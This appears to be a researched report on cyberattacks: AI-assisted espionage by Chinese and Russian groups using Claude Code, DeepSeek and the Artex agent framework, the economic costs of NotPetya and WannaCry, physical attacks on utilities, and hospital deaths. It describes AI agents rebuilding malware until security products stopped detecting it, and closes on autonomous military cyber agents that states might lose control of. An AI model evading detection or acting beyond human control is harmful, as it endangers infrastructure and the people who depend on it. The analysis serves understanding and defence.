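SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes 13 servers in Hong Kong that the security company Hunt.io found in June 2026. The servers held victims' source code, exploit scripts and the operators' logs. The operators used Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to rework exploits and write fake login pages. They stole employee data from a Thai government system and exposed passwords in an Afghan one. They also attacked financial firms, so the campaign may have mixed spying with crime.

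A Russian operation shows more of what AI can do after a break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links it to Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds hack. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. That count includes organisations the group had only scouted or planned to attack, although Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, writes that the campaign "hit" all of them. The group took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

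AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. People mainly adjusted the automated workflows. The operators also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, recovering its architecture, its list of components, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. AI can help a thief understand a stolen design, but it doesn't supply the factory or the experienced workers needed to build it.

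AI may also help spies handle the volume of data they steal. The Russian group used it to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes. If a few valuable documents produce most of the benefit, as they did for East Germany, faster sorting could matter as much as faster hacking, though nobody has yet measured this. Only one of the cases involved any of Anthropic's strongest models, and it had nothing to do with hacking, so the cases don't show what those models could add.

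Much of the evidence from the autumn of 2026 concerns Artex, a program that coordinates AI agents to test a network's defences. A Chinese engineer released it in July, and hackers soon adopted it. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon, that have used it to speed up work they were already doing.

Another is Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that since September the group has broken into organisations in government, defence, aerospace, energy and other fields. In several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Most of its attempts failed, but when an attempt costs almost nothing, a group can fail at hundreds of organisations and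 still have many victims.

Speed can expose spies, who usually want to stay hidden. Artex does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of traffic are easy to recognise. Joe Lin, who runs a US company that develops offensive cyber tools, said that Artex's users give up stealth and depth (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*).

US officials told The New York Times in December that hackers tied to China had most likely used Artex against systems of the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, and that AI had probably allowed several intrusions in quick succession. It was not clear how significant the breaches were, so they could be the most serious AI-assisted spying so far or fairly minor. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes the hackers' link to China as suspected and notes that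 Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

### How spying can prepare for sabotage

In February 2024 US agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt or destroy systems in a major crisis or war with the United States. It had been inside some networks for at least five years. The group hijacked hundreds of outdated routers to hide its origin, according to TechSpot.

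The agencies inferred this purpose mostly from the choice of targets, many of which had little value for espionage. One was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The security company Dragos found that the group had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days. The group had collected information on operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which is more useful for sabotage than for political intelligence. China has denied involvement, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting and linked them to American support for Taiwan.

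In other cases, it is less clear whether the intruders are spying or preparing sabotage. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning from two US agencies and a military cyber unit, describes a Chinese contractor that stole data from more than 300 organisations in 2024. The contractor also installed remote-access software on energy systems in Taiwan in 2021 and targeted an American water district in 2026. The warning gives no evidence of a plan for sabotage, but this kind of access could be used for it. The SolarWinds spies could also have used their malicious update to wipe data at thousands of customers.

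This makes it hard to put a single cost on such an intrusion. Suppose a utility would have to spend $5 million to remove an intruder, but each year the intruder remains there is a 1% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss from an attack is then $100 million a year, twenty times the cost of removal, even if no attack ever happens. The 1% is invented, and the real probability depends on politics, including how much fear of retaliation restrains the attacker.

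Governments can also have trouble telling whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Spying is routine between rivals, but preparing to cut off a city's water is a threat, and a government that mistakes one for the other may overreact or fail to act. AI agents could make the problem worse by giving states access to many more networks than their staff could enter by hand. So far, though, the best-documented AI tools are easy to detect, and access meant for a future war is only useful if it stays hidden until then.

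## What have the most damaging cyberattacks cost?

NotPetya, at about $10 billion, is the costliest cyberattack for which anyone has published a detailed estimate. Much larger figures circulate for worms of the early 2000s, up to $73 billion in today's money, but nobody has shown how those figures were calculated. NotPetya and the earlier worms all spread before AI could help much with hacking, so their costs are evidence of how much damage cyberattacks can do without much help from AI.

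### What the two worms of 2017 did

WannaCry came from North Korea in May 2017. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and within about seven hours it had infected roughly 230,000 computers, including some in English hospitals. Before encrypting files, the worm checked whether a meaningless web address led to a live page, and it did not encrypt them if the page existed. The damage slowed sharply after a security researcher found the address and registered it for a small fee. WannaCry failed as extortion, according to Halstead and Righetti. Very few victims paid, and the attackers had no way to tell whose computer a payment was for.

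NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence had planted a back door in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file taxes. From there the worm spread through company networks using a leaked American exploit. It also collected passwords from infected machines, which let it into computers that had been patched against the exploit. Victims saw a demand for $300, but the attackers kept no record of the decryption keys, so paying was useless. A Ukrainian official said that about 10% of the country's computers failed that day and that half of those were beyond repair.

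The worm reached more than 60 countries, including Russia, often through the Ukrainian offices of foreign companies. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while its staff handled most of the usual cargo by hand. The drug maker Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines.

### Adding up the damage from NotPetya

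Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that estimates NotPetya's cost and explains the method. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles for listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the worm had hit. They used eight, which had reported these costs:

| Company | Business | Reported cost |
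|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $670 million |
| FedEx | Deliveries | $400 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $117 million |
| Nuance | Dictation software | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million |
| Total | | about $1.8 billion |

They then compared each of 233 customers of these companies with businesses of similar size in the same country and industry that did not buy from any of the eight. Profits in the two groups had moved together before the attack, but afterwards the customers' yearly profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the other group. The fall was 2.9% of assets for customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Companies that sold to the eight victims showed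 no clear loss either.

Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' lost profits at $7.3 billion, which they call a conservative estimate. Halstead and Righetti add the two figures:

$1.8 billion + $7.3 billion = $9.1 billion

That is about $12.4 billion in 2026 prices.

The $7.3 billion estimate is less reliable than it looks. The averages in the paper imply that the affected customers held about $9.1 trillion in assets and earned about $560 billion a year. Crosignani and colleagues seem to have reached $7.3 billion by taking 1.3% of those earnings. But the fall they measured was 1.3% of assets, which would be about $118 billion. That loss is also implausible, because it would mean that some of the world's largest companies lost a fifth of their profits to a few weeks of disruption at one supplier. The 1.3% is an average that weights all customers equally, although the largest ones hold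 most of the assets. The study is good evidence that the damage spread to customers, but weak evidence of how much they lost.

Halstead and Righetti discuss other reasons why $9.1 billion could be too high. If a buyer turned to one of Merck's rivals, the rival gained the sale that Merck lost, and society lost little. Comparing customers' profits with those of similar companies can even count such a switch twice, since one group's profits fall while the other's rise. Some sales were only delayed. Beiersdorf, for instance, moved €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next.

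The figure could also be too low. It leaves out government agencies, hospitals and all Ukrainian companies, although three-quarters of the infected computers were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti get roughly $17 billion when they add Ukraine and allow for its lower incomes. Even that estimate understates the harm in Ukraine, because losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one.

Insurance data also point to a higher direct loss. *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, a 2019 paper from the insurance data company Verisk, puts insured losses above $3 billion, with more than 80% of that from two victims. Those two victims' losses alone would exceed the $1.8 billion that all eight companies reported. Verisk also found that FedEx's cost had grown to about $1 billion, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* gives nearly $2 billion for Merck. Using these two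 figures in the table would double the direct loss to about $3.7 billion. However, insurance claims and company accounts don't measure losses in the same way.

A cruder method gives a much lower total. Ukraine's finance minister said NotPetya might have cost the country up to 0.5% of its yearly output, or $560 million. One expert estimated that it infected 500,000 computers there.

$560 million ÷ 500,000 ≈ $1,100 per computer

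Halstead and Righetti then assume the cost per infected computer rises in proportion to a country's output per person. Germany's was 17 times Ukraine's, so they estimate a cost of about $19,000 per infected computer in Germany. Their total for all affected countries is $2.6 billion.

They have good reason to trust this estimate less. The 500,000 comes from an anonymous employee of a Ukrainian security company, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called the early damage figures "rather arbitrary calculations". Tom Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, could not find a method behind the 0.5%, which the minister had offered as his boldest assumption. If the true share was 0.2%, the same calculation would give a worldwide total of only about $1 billion.

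The most widely quoted figure, $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, then the White House's homeland security adviser. He published no calculations, so its closeness to $9.1 billion doesn't confirm either number. Ten billion dollars is still a sensible round figure, but the real cost could easily have been a third of that or twice as much.

### The cost of WannaCry

Nobody has made a careful estimate of WannaCry's worldwide cost. Halstead and Righetti get an upper figure by assuming that each infection cost as much as one by NotPetya. In 2023 prices, NotPetya's $9.1 billion is $11.3 billion, which they spread over about 664,000 computers:

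$11.3 billion ÷ 664,000 ≈ $17,000 per computer

$17,000 × 230,000 ≈ $4 billion

The real cost per computer was probably lower for WannaCry than for NotPetya, which made the whole disk unusable. WannaCry mostly encrypted data files, and some victims could recover theirs without a key.

They base the lower figure of about $1 billion on a study of English hospitals, which put the cost there at £6 million. They scale this up to the whole English health service and then to the world, and they have little confidence in the result. The answer depends heavily on the starting point. Britain's health department put the cost to the health service at £92 million, about 15 times as much. If the world economy had lost the same share of its output as the health service lost of its budget, the two British figures would imply worldwide damage of $4.4 billion and $68 billion. The higher number is surely wrong,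 because the health service was one of the worst-hit victims and so doesn't represent the world economy.

The cyber-risk company Cyence produced two other estimates of WannaCry's cost, $4 billion and $8 billion, but Halstead and Righetti could not find the calculations behind them. Their own range of $1 billion to $4 billion is reasonable, though it rests on much less evidence than the NotPetya estimate. Insurers paid for very little of the damage. Verisk puts insured losses at $50 million to $60 million, perhaps because WannaCry hit fewer large companies with business-interruption insurance than NotPetya did.

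### Did earlier worms cost more?

Johansmeyer, who used to run a Verisk unit that estimates disaster losses for insurers, thinks NotPetya's reputation is exaggerated. His database lists 21 cyber disasters since 1998 that each hit many organisations and cost at least $800 million in 2023 prices. Their losses total up to $310.4 billion, an average of $14.8 billion each. NotPetya cost $11.9 billion after adjusting for inflation, about 20% less than the average. Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for more than 40% of the total.

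A newer version, in *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), has 24 events, whose costs total about $356 billion in 2025 prices. It draws on 93 estimates from 20 sources, including news sites and corporate blogs. The table shows the five costliest events and the two worms of 2017.

| Event | Year | Published estimates | His choice | In 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $30–37.1 billion | $37 billion | $73 billion |
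| MyDoom | 2004 | $4–38.5 billion | $38 billion | $72.8 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | $9–19.8 billion | $18.9 billion | $39.6 billion |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $7.7–15 billion | $15 billion | $32.3 billion |
| Yaha | 2003 | $11.1 billion | $11.1 billion | $21.7 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $3–57 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| WannaCry | 2017 | $4 billion | $4 billion | $5.2 billion |

Halstead and Righetti object that the big early figures, which the older database gives as $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, have no published method behind them. Estimates of SoBig's cost presented at a single US congressional hearing in November 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Another source in the database says that the Melissa worm of 1999 cost more than $1 billion, but its creator's plea agreement mentions only "more than $80 million". These two figures are far apart but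 don't strictly conflict, because the plea agreement gives only a minimum.

Many of the largest figures come from Mi2g, a British security firm that used a secret model. Critics said it had a financial interest in alarming numbers. Mi2g's data imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. In a yearly survey of American organisations, run with the FBI, losses grew only 1.6-fold over the same period. If Mi2g's 1999 figure is right but damage grew at the survey's rate, attacks in 2003 cost about $4 billion, not the $120 billion that Mi2g's data imply. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

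Johansmeyer admits most of this. He writes that information about methods is "virtually non-existent" and that his choices depend on his own judgement. In the older database, he generally used a high figure when sources disagreed, partly to show that even generous estimates put the cost of cyber disasters below what many people fear. The newer version doesn't always do this. For the MOVEit data theft of 2023, he chose $1 billion over published estimates of up to $15.8 billion, after insurers told him that the losses were below $1 billion.

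Johansmeyer's defence of the early figures is weaker. He treats Mi2g as credible and suggests that other experts' criticism of it is a sign of its credibility, which doesn't follow. Five of the eight estimates for MyDoom are exactly $38 billion, but they may all be copies of one another. Verisk's 2019 paper also gives $38 billion for MyDoom and $37 billion for SoBig, and credits both figures to internal research by the unit that Johansmeyer helped to run at the time.

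Part of his argument gets stronger if the early figures are inflated, because correcting them would make past cyber disasters look even smaller. The $356 billion covers more than a quarter of a century, yet natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone, and fraud and other cybercrime may cost $500 billion in one year.

His other conclusions do depend on those figures. If every estimate for 1998 to 2004 were ten times too high and the later ones were right, the average event would have cost about $4 billion, and NotPetya would have cost more than three times that much. The decline that Johansmeyer sees in yearly losses would also mostly disappear. On his figures, they fell from about $42 billion in 1998–2004 to $3 billion in 2005–2025. With the early estimates divided by ten, they would have fallen only from about $4 billion to $3 billion.

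The record also can't show how bad a future attack could be, since both worms of 2017 could easily have done more damage. The newer list also includes an event that wasn't an attack, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a shared service failed after a faulty update.

### Damage as a share of the economy

A loss of $10 billion means little to the world economy but could ruin a small country. Cyber insurance researchers Martin Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco therefore judge whether an attack is economically significant by comparing its losses with a threshold of 0.2% to 2% of a country's yearly output. For the United States in 2017, that range was roughly $39 billion to $390 billion.

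Johansmeyer reports that only SoBig and MyDoom reached the threshold, each with damage above 0.3% of US output. These percentages count all of the damage as if it happened in the United States, because nobody can divide it between countries. If the early damage estimates are ten times too high, both worms fall far below the threshold.

NotPetya probably met the yardstick only in Ukraine, where the minister's figure of 0.5% is well above the lower limit. Even its worldwide cost of $10 billion would have been only about 0.05% of US output. So no cyberattack has clearly done significant damage to a large economy by this measure.

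### Jaguar Land Rover and the attacks of 2026

A single company's shutdown can still cost more than £1 billion. In late August 2025 hackers broke into the systems of Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker. The company shut down its computers and stopped production for five weeks from 1 September. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that estimate of the cost to the UK and links the attack to a loose group of hackers called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters.

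The £1.9 billion figure (about $2.5 billion) is an estimate by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents on a five-point scale. By that estimate, the attack was the costliest in British history and cost about a quarter as much as NotPetya. The centre counts lost production, the response to the attack, the rebuilding of computer systems and suppliers' losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The attackers targeted only one organisation, but the attack affected more than 5,000.

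The estimate dates from October 2025, when the company was still restarting its factories and the centre did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. Wells (2025) gives a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, though the cost could be higher if the attack seriously damaged operational technology. Some production may have been delayed rather than lost, as with NotPetya, if the company built the cars later.

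The loss is about 0.06% of Britain's yearly output of roughly £3 trillion, well below the 0.2% yardstick. But most of it occurred within a few weeks, so it showed up in the national figures. In its first estimate for September 2025, the Office for National Statistics found that British output fell by 0.1% and vehicle manufacturing by more than a quarter.

It is too early to say whether any attack in 2026 cost more. In late November alone, hackers attacked FIFA and broke into a US Air Force cloud platform, and Britain's welfare department took down its online benefits and pensions services after a cyber incident whose cause investigators had not yet established. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that experts think ransomware has increased but that the records are too incomplete to measure the overall trend.

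Early figures can also be badly wrong. After a breach of the education platform Canvas in April 2026, the attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people, but public filings had confirmed only about 18,400 by mid-year.

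## What physical damage and deaths have cyberattacks caused, and why not more?

Hackers have broken machines and cut off power, heating and water, but most of the services they stopped were running again within two days. No known cyberattack has killed anyone by damaging industrial equipment. The best evidence of deaths comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals, which may have killed several dozen older Americans between 2016 and 2021.

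| Date | Target | Physical effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Uranium enrichment plant, Iran | About 1,000 centrifuges broken | Months to replace them |
| December 2015 | Three electricity distributors, Ukraine | About 225,000 customers without power | Up to 6 hours |
| December 2016 | Substation near Kyiv, Ukraine | About a fifth of the city's power lost | About 1 hour |
| August 2017 | Petrochemical plant, Saudi Arabia | Emergency shutdown | Days |
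| June 2022 | Steelworks, Iran | Spill of molten steel and a fire | Disputed |
| January 2024 | Heating company in Lviv, Ukraine | More than 600 apartment blocks without heating | About 2 days |
| December 2025 | Wind and solar farms, Poland | Remote control lost at 30 or more sites | No loss of power |
| July 2026 | Small gas-fired generator, Britain | Generator offline | 4 days |
| July 2026 | Water works in at least 12 US states | Low pressure, flooding, notices to boil water | About 2 hours in one town, longer elsewhere |

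### From Stuxnet to the Polish wind farms

Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built, took over the controllers that set the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It made the machines spin too fast or too slowly while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Even so, the plant's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010.

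In Ukraine in 2015, Russian hackers who had spent months inside the companies' networks opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand. A year later the same group used software that could operate breakers by itself and cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 that the hackers also meant to disable the devices that protect equipment from electrical faults, so that engineers would damage the equipment when they restored the power. That part of the attack failed. If Slowik is right, the length of the outage is a poor measure of how much harm the hackers intended.

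The Triton attack on a Saudi plant could have been the deadliest. The malware targeted the safety controllers that stop the plant when temperatures or pressures become dangerous. With those controllers disabled, a later accident or attack could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The attackers apparently made a mistake, and the controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware.

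Accounts of the Iranian steelworks attack conflict. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) attribute it in *The End of the Gray Zone?* to Israel, which has not claimed responsibility. They describe a spill of molten steel that started a fire. The hackers, who called themselves Predatory Sparrow, published a video of it. But the company's chief executive said it had thwarted the attack, and an Iranian news outlet reported that a power cut had already stopped production.

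In Lviv, hackers made heating controllers register the wrong temperatures, so the system pumped cold water to homes in freezing weather. Dragos, which analysed the malware, found that the intruders had probably entered the network nine months earlier.

A cyberattack can also support a military operation. Bahrami and colleagues write that Caracas briefly lost power as US forces entered Venezuela in January 2026, and they attribute the outage to a US cyber operation.

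Poland came close to a heating failure during cold, snowy weather on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes cyberattacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and on a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, a national cyber incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. At the farms, the attackers disabled the controllers that link each site to the grid operator, often using passwords unchanged since installation. The operators lost remote control, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

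At the heating plant, intruders had stolen administrators' passwords months before the attack, although CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the people who carried it out. The attackers sent out software to wipe the plant's computers, but a security program detected and blocked it.

### The attacks of July 2026

A British government spokesperson confirmed an "incident" at a small generator, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026), but the government has not publicly blamed anyone. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that officials had confirmed an Iran-linked attack, but the statement it quotes doesn't mention Iran. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) attributes most of the other details to a single Telegraph article.

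The site was a "peaker" plant, which runs briefly when other supplies fall short. It was one of about 300 in Britain, according to *Energy on the front line* (Blackman, 2026). A government source told the Telegraph that the plant's output was "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity. The four-day outage is more worrying than the loss of output. Phil Tonkin of Dragos warned that attackers can often repeat this kind of attack at many sites.

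The American attacks affected far more people. They began around 26 July. Within days, the FBI and the EPA, the US environmental regulator, confirmed in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that water companies in at least seven states had reported incidents. The attackers found pump and valve controllers connected directly to the internet, then changed the devices' passwords and network addresses so that operators could no longer monitor or control them. CISA (2026) confirmed that people in some places had to boil their water and that some utilities had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period.

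ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reports that by early August at least 12 states had reported possible attacks on their water systems, but there was no widespread disruption to water supplies. CISA later counted more than 100 water systems that hackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of the over 150,000 water and wastewater systems in the United States.

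The effects in most places were mild. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that workers in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, took manual control of a pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted attacks by state and graded their severity. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists 55 attacks from that count, 36 of them in Minnesota. CSIS rated only one higher than "medium-low". That attack was in Georgia, where hackers locked out the operators and shut down a pumping station, which lowered water pressure and raised the risk of contamination.

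Small Wars Journal suggests that Iran singled out Minnesota because of its importance in American politics. A simpler explanation is that neighbouring utilities often use the same contractors. The FBI and EPA noted that several victims had similar network setups from outside suppliers, which could let attackers reuse a method that had worked.

Iran is the main suspect, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies blame its Revolutionary Guard. It is less clear whether anyone has claimed the attacks. McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that no known Iranian group had done so, while CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* attributes a claim to CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to the Guard. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, thinks Iran was probably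 behind both the British and American attacks but warns that another country could have imitated Iran.

### Deaths from attacks on hospitals

The main statistical evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023), which links a list of ransomware attacks on US hospitals to the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Hospitals under attack often turn ambulances away, so patients admitted during an attack may be more or less ill than usual. The study therefore looks at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, and compares the change in their death rate with the trend at hospitals that had not been attacked.

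About 3 in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there. During a ransomware attack, this rose to about 4 in 100. Researchers estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

An increase of one death per 100 patients implies that only 4,000 to 7,000 people were in the affected group, so the result depends on a fairly small number of deaths. The estimate also leaves out younger patients, people whose ambulances had to travel further, and those whose treatment the hospital postponed. The full toll was therefore probably higher, but the study can't show by how much or identify which patients would otherwise have lived.

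US government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million. The deaths in the study would then represent a loss of $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion over six years:

42 × $13 million ≈ $0.5 billion

67 × $13 million ≈ $0.9 billion

That is at most about $150 million a year, far less than Americans lose to fraud. But the usual estimates of ransomware's cost leave these deaths out.

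Investigators have linked very few individual deaths to cyberattacks. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. A year later the NHS trust that runs King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack was one of several contributing factors. The finding doesn't show that the patient would have survived with a prompt result.

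It is hard to prove that a cyberattack caused a death. In 2020 a woman died after ransomware forced a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, to turn her ambulance away. Prosecutors investigated whether the hackers had caused her death but concluded that she would probably have died anyway. Deaths from a heating or power failure would be just as hard to trace, because a death certificate might list only a heart attack.

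Some attackers may have meant to hurt people directly. CSIS describes an Iranian attempt in April 2020 to poison Israeli water by raising its chlorine level. But water operators told McLaughlin that poisoning a supply remotely might be difficult.

### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist, argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers can't easily make an attack fast, intense and controlled all at once. They depend on flaws in other people's systems, which they have to study without being noticed. If they rush, they have less time to find a way to do serious damage. An attack that spreads more widely does more harm, but it also reaches systems the hackers haven't studied, where they can't predict its effects.

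Most past attacks fit this pattern. Stuxnet was precise but took years to develop. NotPetya did far more economic damage, but Russia lost control of it and it spread back into Russia. The American water attacks hit dozens of utilities within days but mostly locked operators out. Triton took a long time to prepare and still went wrong. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, which predates the AI models of 2026, John Halstead similarly argued that a major attack requires doing many different kinds of task in unfamiliar systems, which sets "a very high capability bar".

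Attacks on Iran's petrol stations are the best counterexample. Bahrami and colleagues report that in October 2021 hackers disabled about 80% of the country's more than 4,300 stations, deliberately spared others and warned the emergency services. In December 2023 they disabled about 70%, even though Iran had had two years to improve its defences. These attacks were large and controlled, and the hackers seem to have chosen when to strike. But the attacks may have needed years of preparation, and they disrupted payments without destroying the fuel supply.

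Maschmeyer describes a tendency, so one exception doesn't refute his theory. This also makes the theory hard to test, because almost any disappointing attack can count as evidence of a trade-off. Some attacks may have done little damage because the hackers made mistakes or never wanted to do more.

### Retaliation, ransom and repairs by hand

Fear of retaliation probably explains some of the restraint. The Chinese hackers who spent years inside American utilities are not known to have used that access to cut off power or water. Russia caused blackouts in Ukraine, which had much less ability to retaliate than the United States. But a state can also hold back to avoid revealing its access or to save it for a war, and restraint alone doesn't show which reason matters most.

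Deterrence is weaker once a war has started. The United States and Israel had been bombing Iran since February 2026, so Iran had less to lose when the water attacks began. Even then, the attacks did limited damage. Alex Orleans, an analyst at the email security company Sublime Security, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran generally seems more interested in frightening people than in outright destruction. Small Wars Journal raises another possibility, that Iran was doing about as much as it could.

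The attack on Poland is harder to reconcile with deterrence. Polish officials blamed Russia, which was not openly at war with Poland, a NATO member. The attackers tried to wipe the computers of a plant that heated hundreds of thousands of homes in winter. Fear of retaliation did not stop them, though it may have influenced their choice of targets.

Criminals hold back for different reasons. They want victims who can pay, and a disaster brings police attention. In May 2021 a ransomware gang hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and many petrol stations ran dry. It paid about $4.4 million, but the US government recovered roughly half of that. The gang said it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society, and it soon announced it was closing. However,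 criminals keep attacking hospitals, so their preference for money doesn't reliably protect lives.

Operators can often limit the damage by running equipment by hand. This worked in Ukraine in 2015 and in Braham in 2026, and the FBI and EPA told water companies to practise it. It requires people who know how the equipment works and can reach it quickly, so a company with few staff and many unmanned sites is more exposed. The public still doesn't know why the British generator took four days to restart. Manual control can't help much if the attack has destroyed the machine.

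### Could AI loosen these limits?

Bahrami and colleagues argue that the main limit on attacks has been how much work human hackers can do. A team can watch only a limited number of networks, and a small change to a target's software may cut off access that took months to gain. AI agents could monitor hundreds of targets, regain lost access and write new exploits as defenders patch old flaws. Attackers would have less need to choose between speed, intensity and control.

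The damage from cyberattacks may not always be temporary. In a 2007 US government test, engineers used a cyberattack to wreck a 27-ton generator by repeatedly connecting it to the grid out of sync. AI agents might also corrupt a company's backups for weeks before an attack, so that the company would later restore corrupted data.

Their main measure compares how fast attackers disrupt systems with how fast defenders recover. Suppose attackers disable 10 water plants a day and engineers can restore 6. The number out of action grows by 4 a day and reaches 40 after ten days. If the utilities then disconnect their controllers from the internet and the attacks stop, the engineers need about another week to restore the rest:

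40 plants ÷ 6 a day ≈ 7 days

AI could make the first number much larger, especially if many utilities rely on the same few repair specialists. But the example also shows why disconnecting equipment is a powerful defence. To cause a long outage, attackers must be able to get back in or destroy equipment that takes months to replace. A blackout across a national grid would take many well-chosen failures at once, so whether attackers could cause a long one is a separate question.

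There is little evidence that AI has already loosened the limits. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that no complete example of a strategic cyber campaign using AI is publicly known. Their strongest case is Israel's series of attacks on Iran, but three of the six operations they list took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They infer that Israel needs AI because people could not monitor so many Iranian networks, and they offer no direct evidence that AI carried out the attacks. The two lead authors work at Dreadnode and Cisco, which sell AI security products.

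In August 2026, five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written code to break into Siemens industrial controllers, according to The Next Web. The water attacks in July, however, mostly involved a different brand, and many of the devices had no protection beyond a default password, so hackers didn't need AI to break into those. So far, AI seems more likely to increase the number of simple attacks than to make each one more destructive.

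Damaging a particular plant remains difficult because attackers can rarely practise on a copy of it. The mistakes in the Triton attack and the failed part of the 2016 Kyiv attack show how easily untested code goes wrong. AI could supply some of the engineering knowledge attackers lack, but no public case yet shows it doing so in a physically destructive attack.

AI could also change who can attack. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion column in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that only countries such as China and Russia have had the knowledge to cause a society-wide collapse, and that they can be deterred. If AI gave the same ability to a terrorist group or a government that expected to fall anyway, the threat of retaliation would do much less to prevent an attack.

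### Military agents that nobody controls

Deterrence could also fail if a state lost control of its own weapon. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) consider AI agents that would plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services gives a state leverage over its enemies.

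A small country might also want one as a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the internet. It would be much cheaper than a nuclear arsenal. Dubber and Lazar fear that states would rush to deploy these agents before testing them properly.

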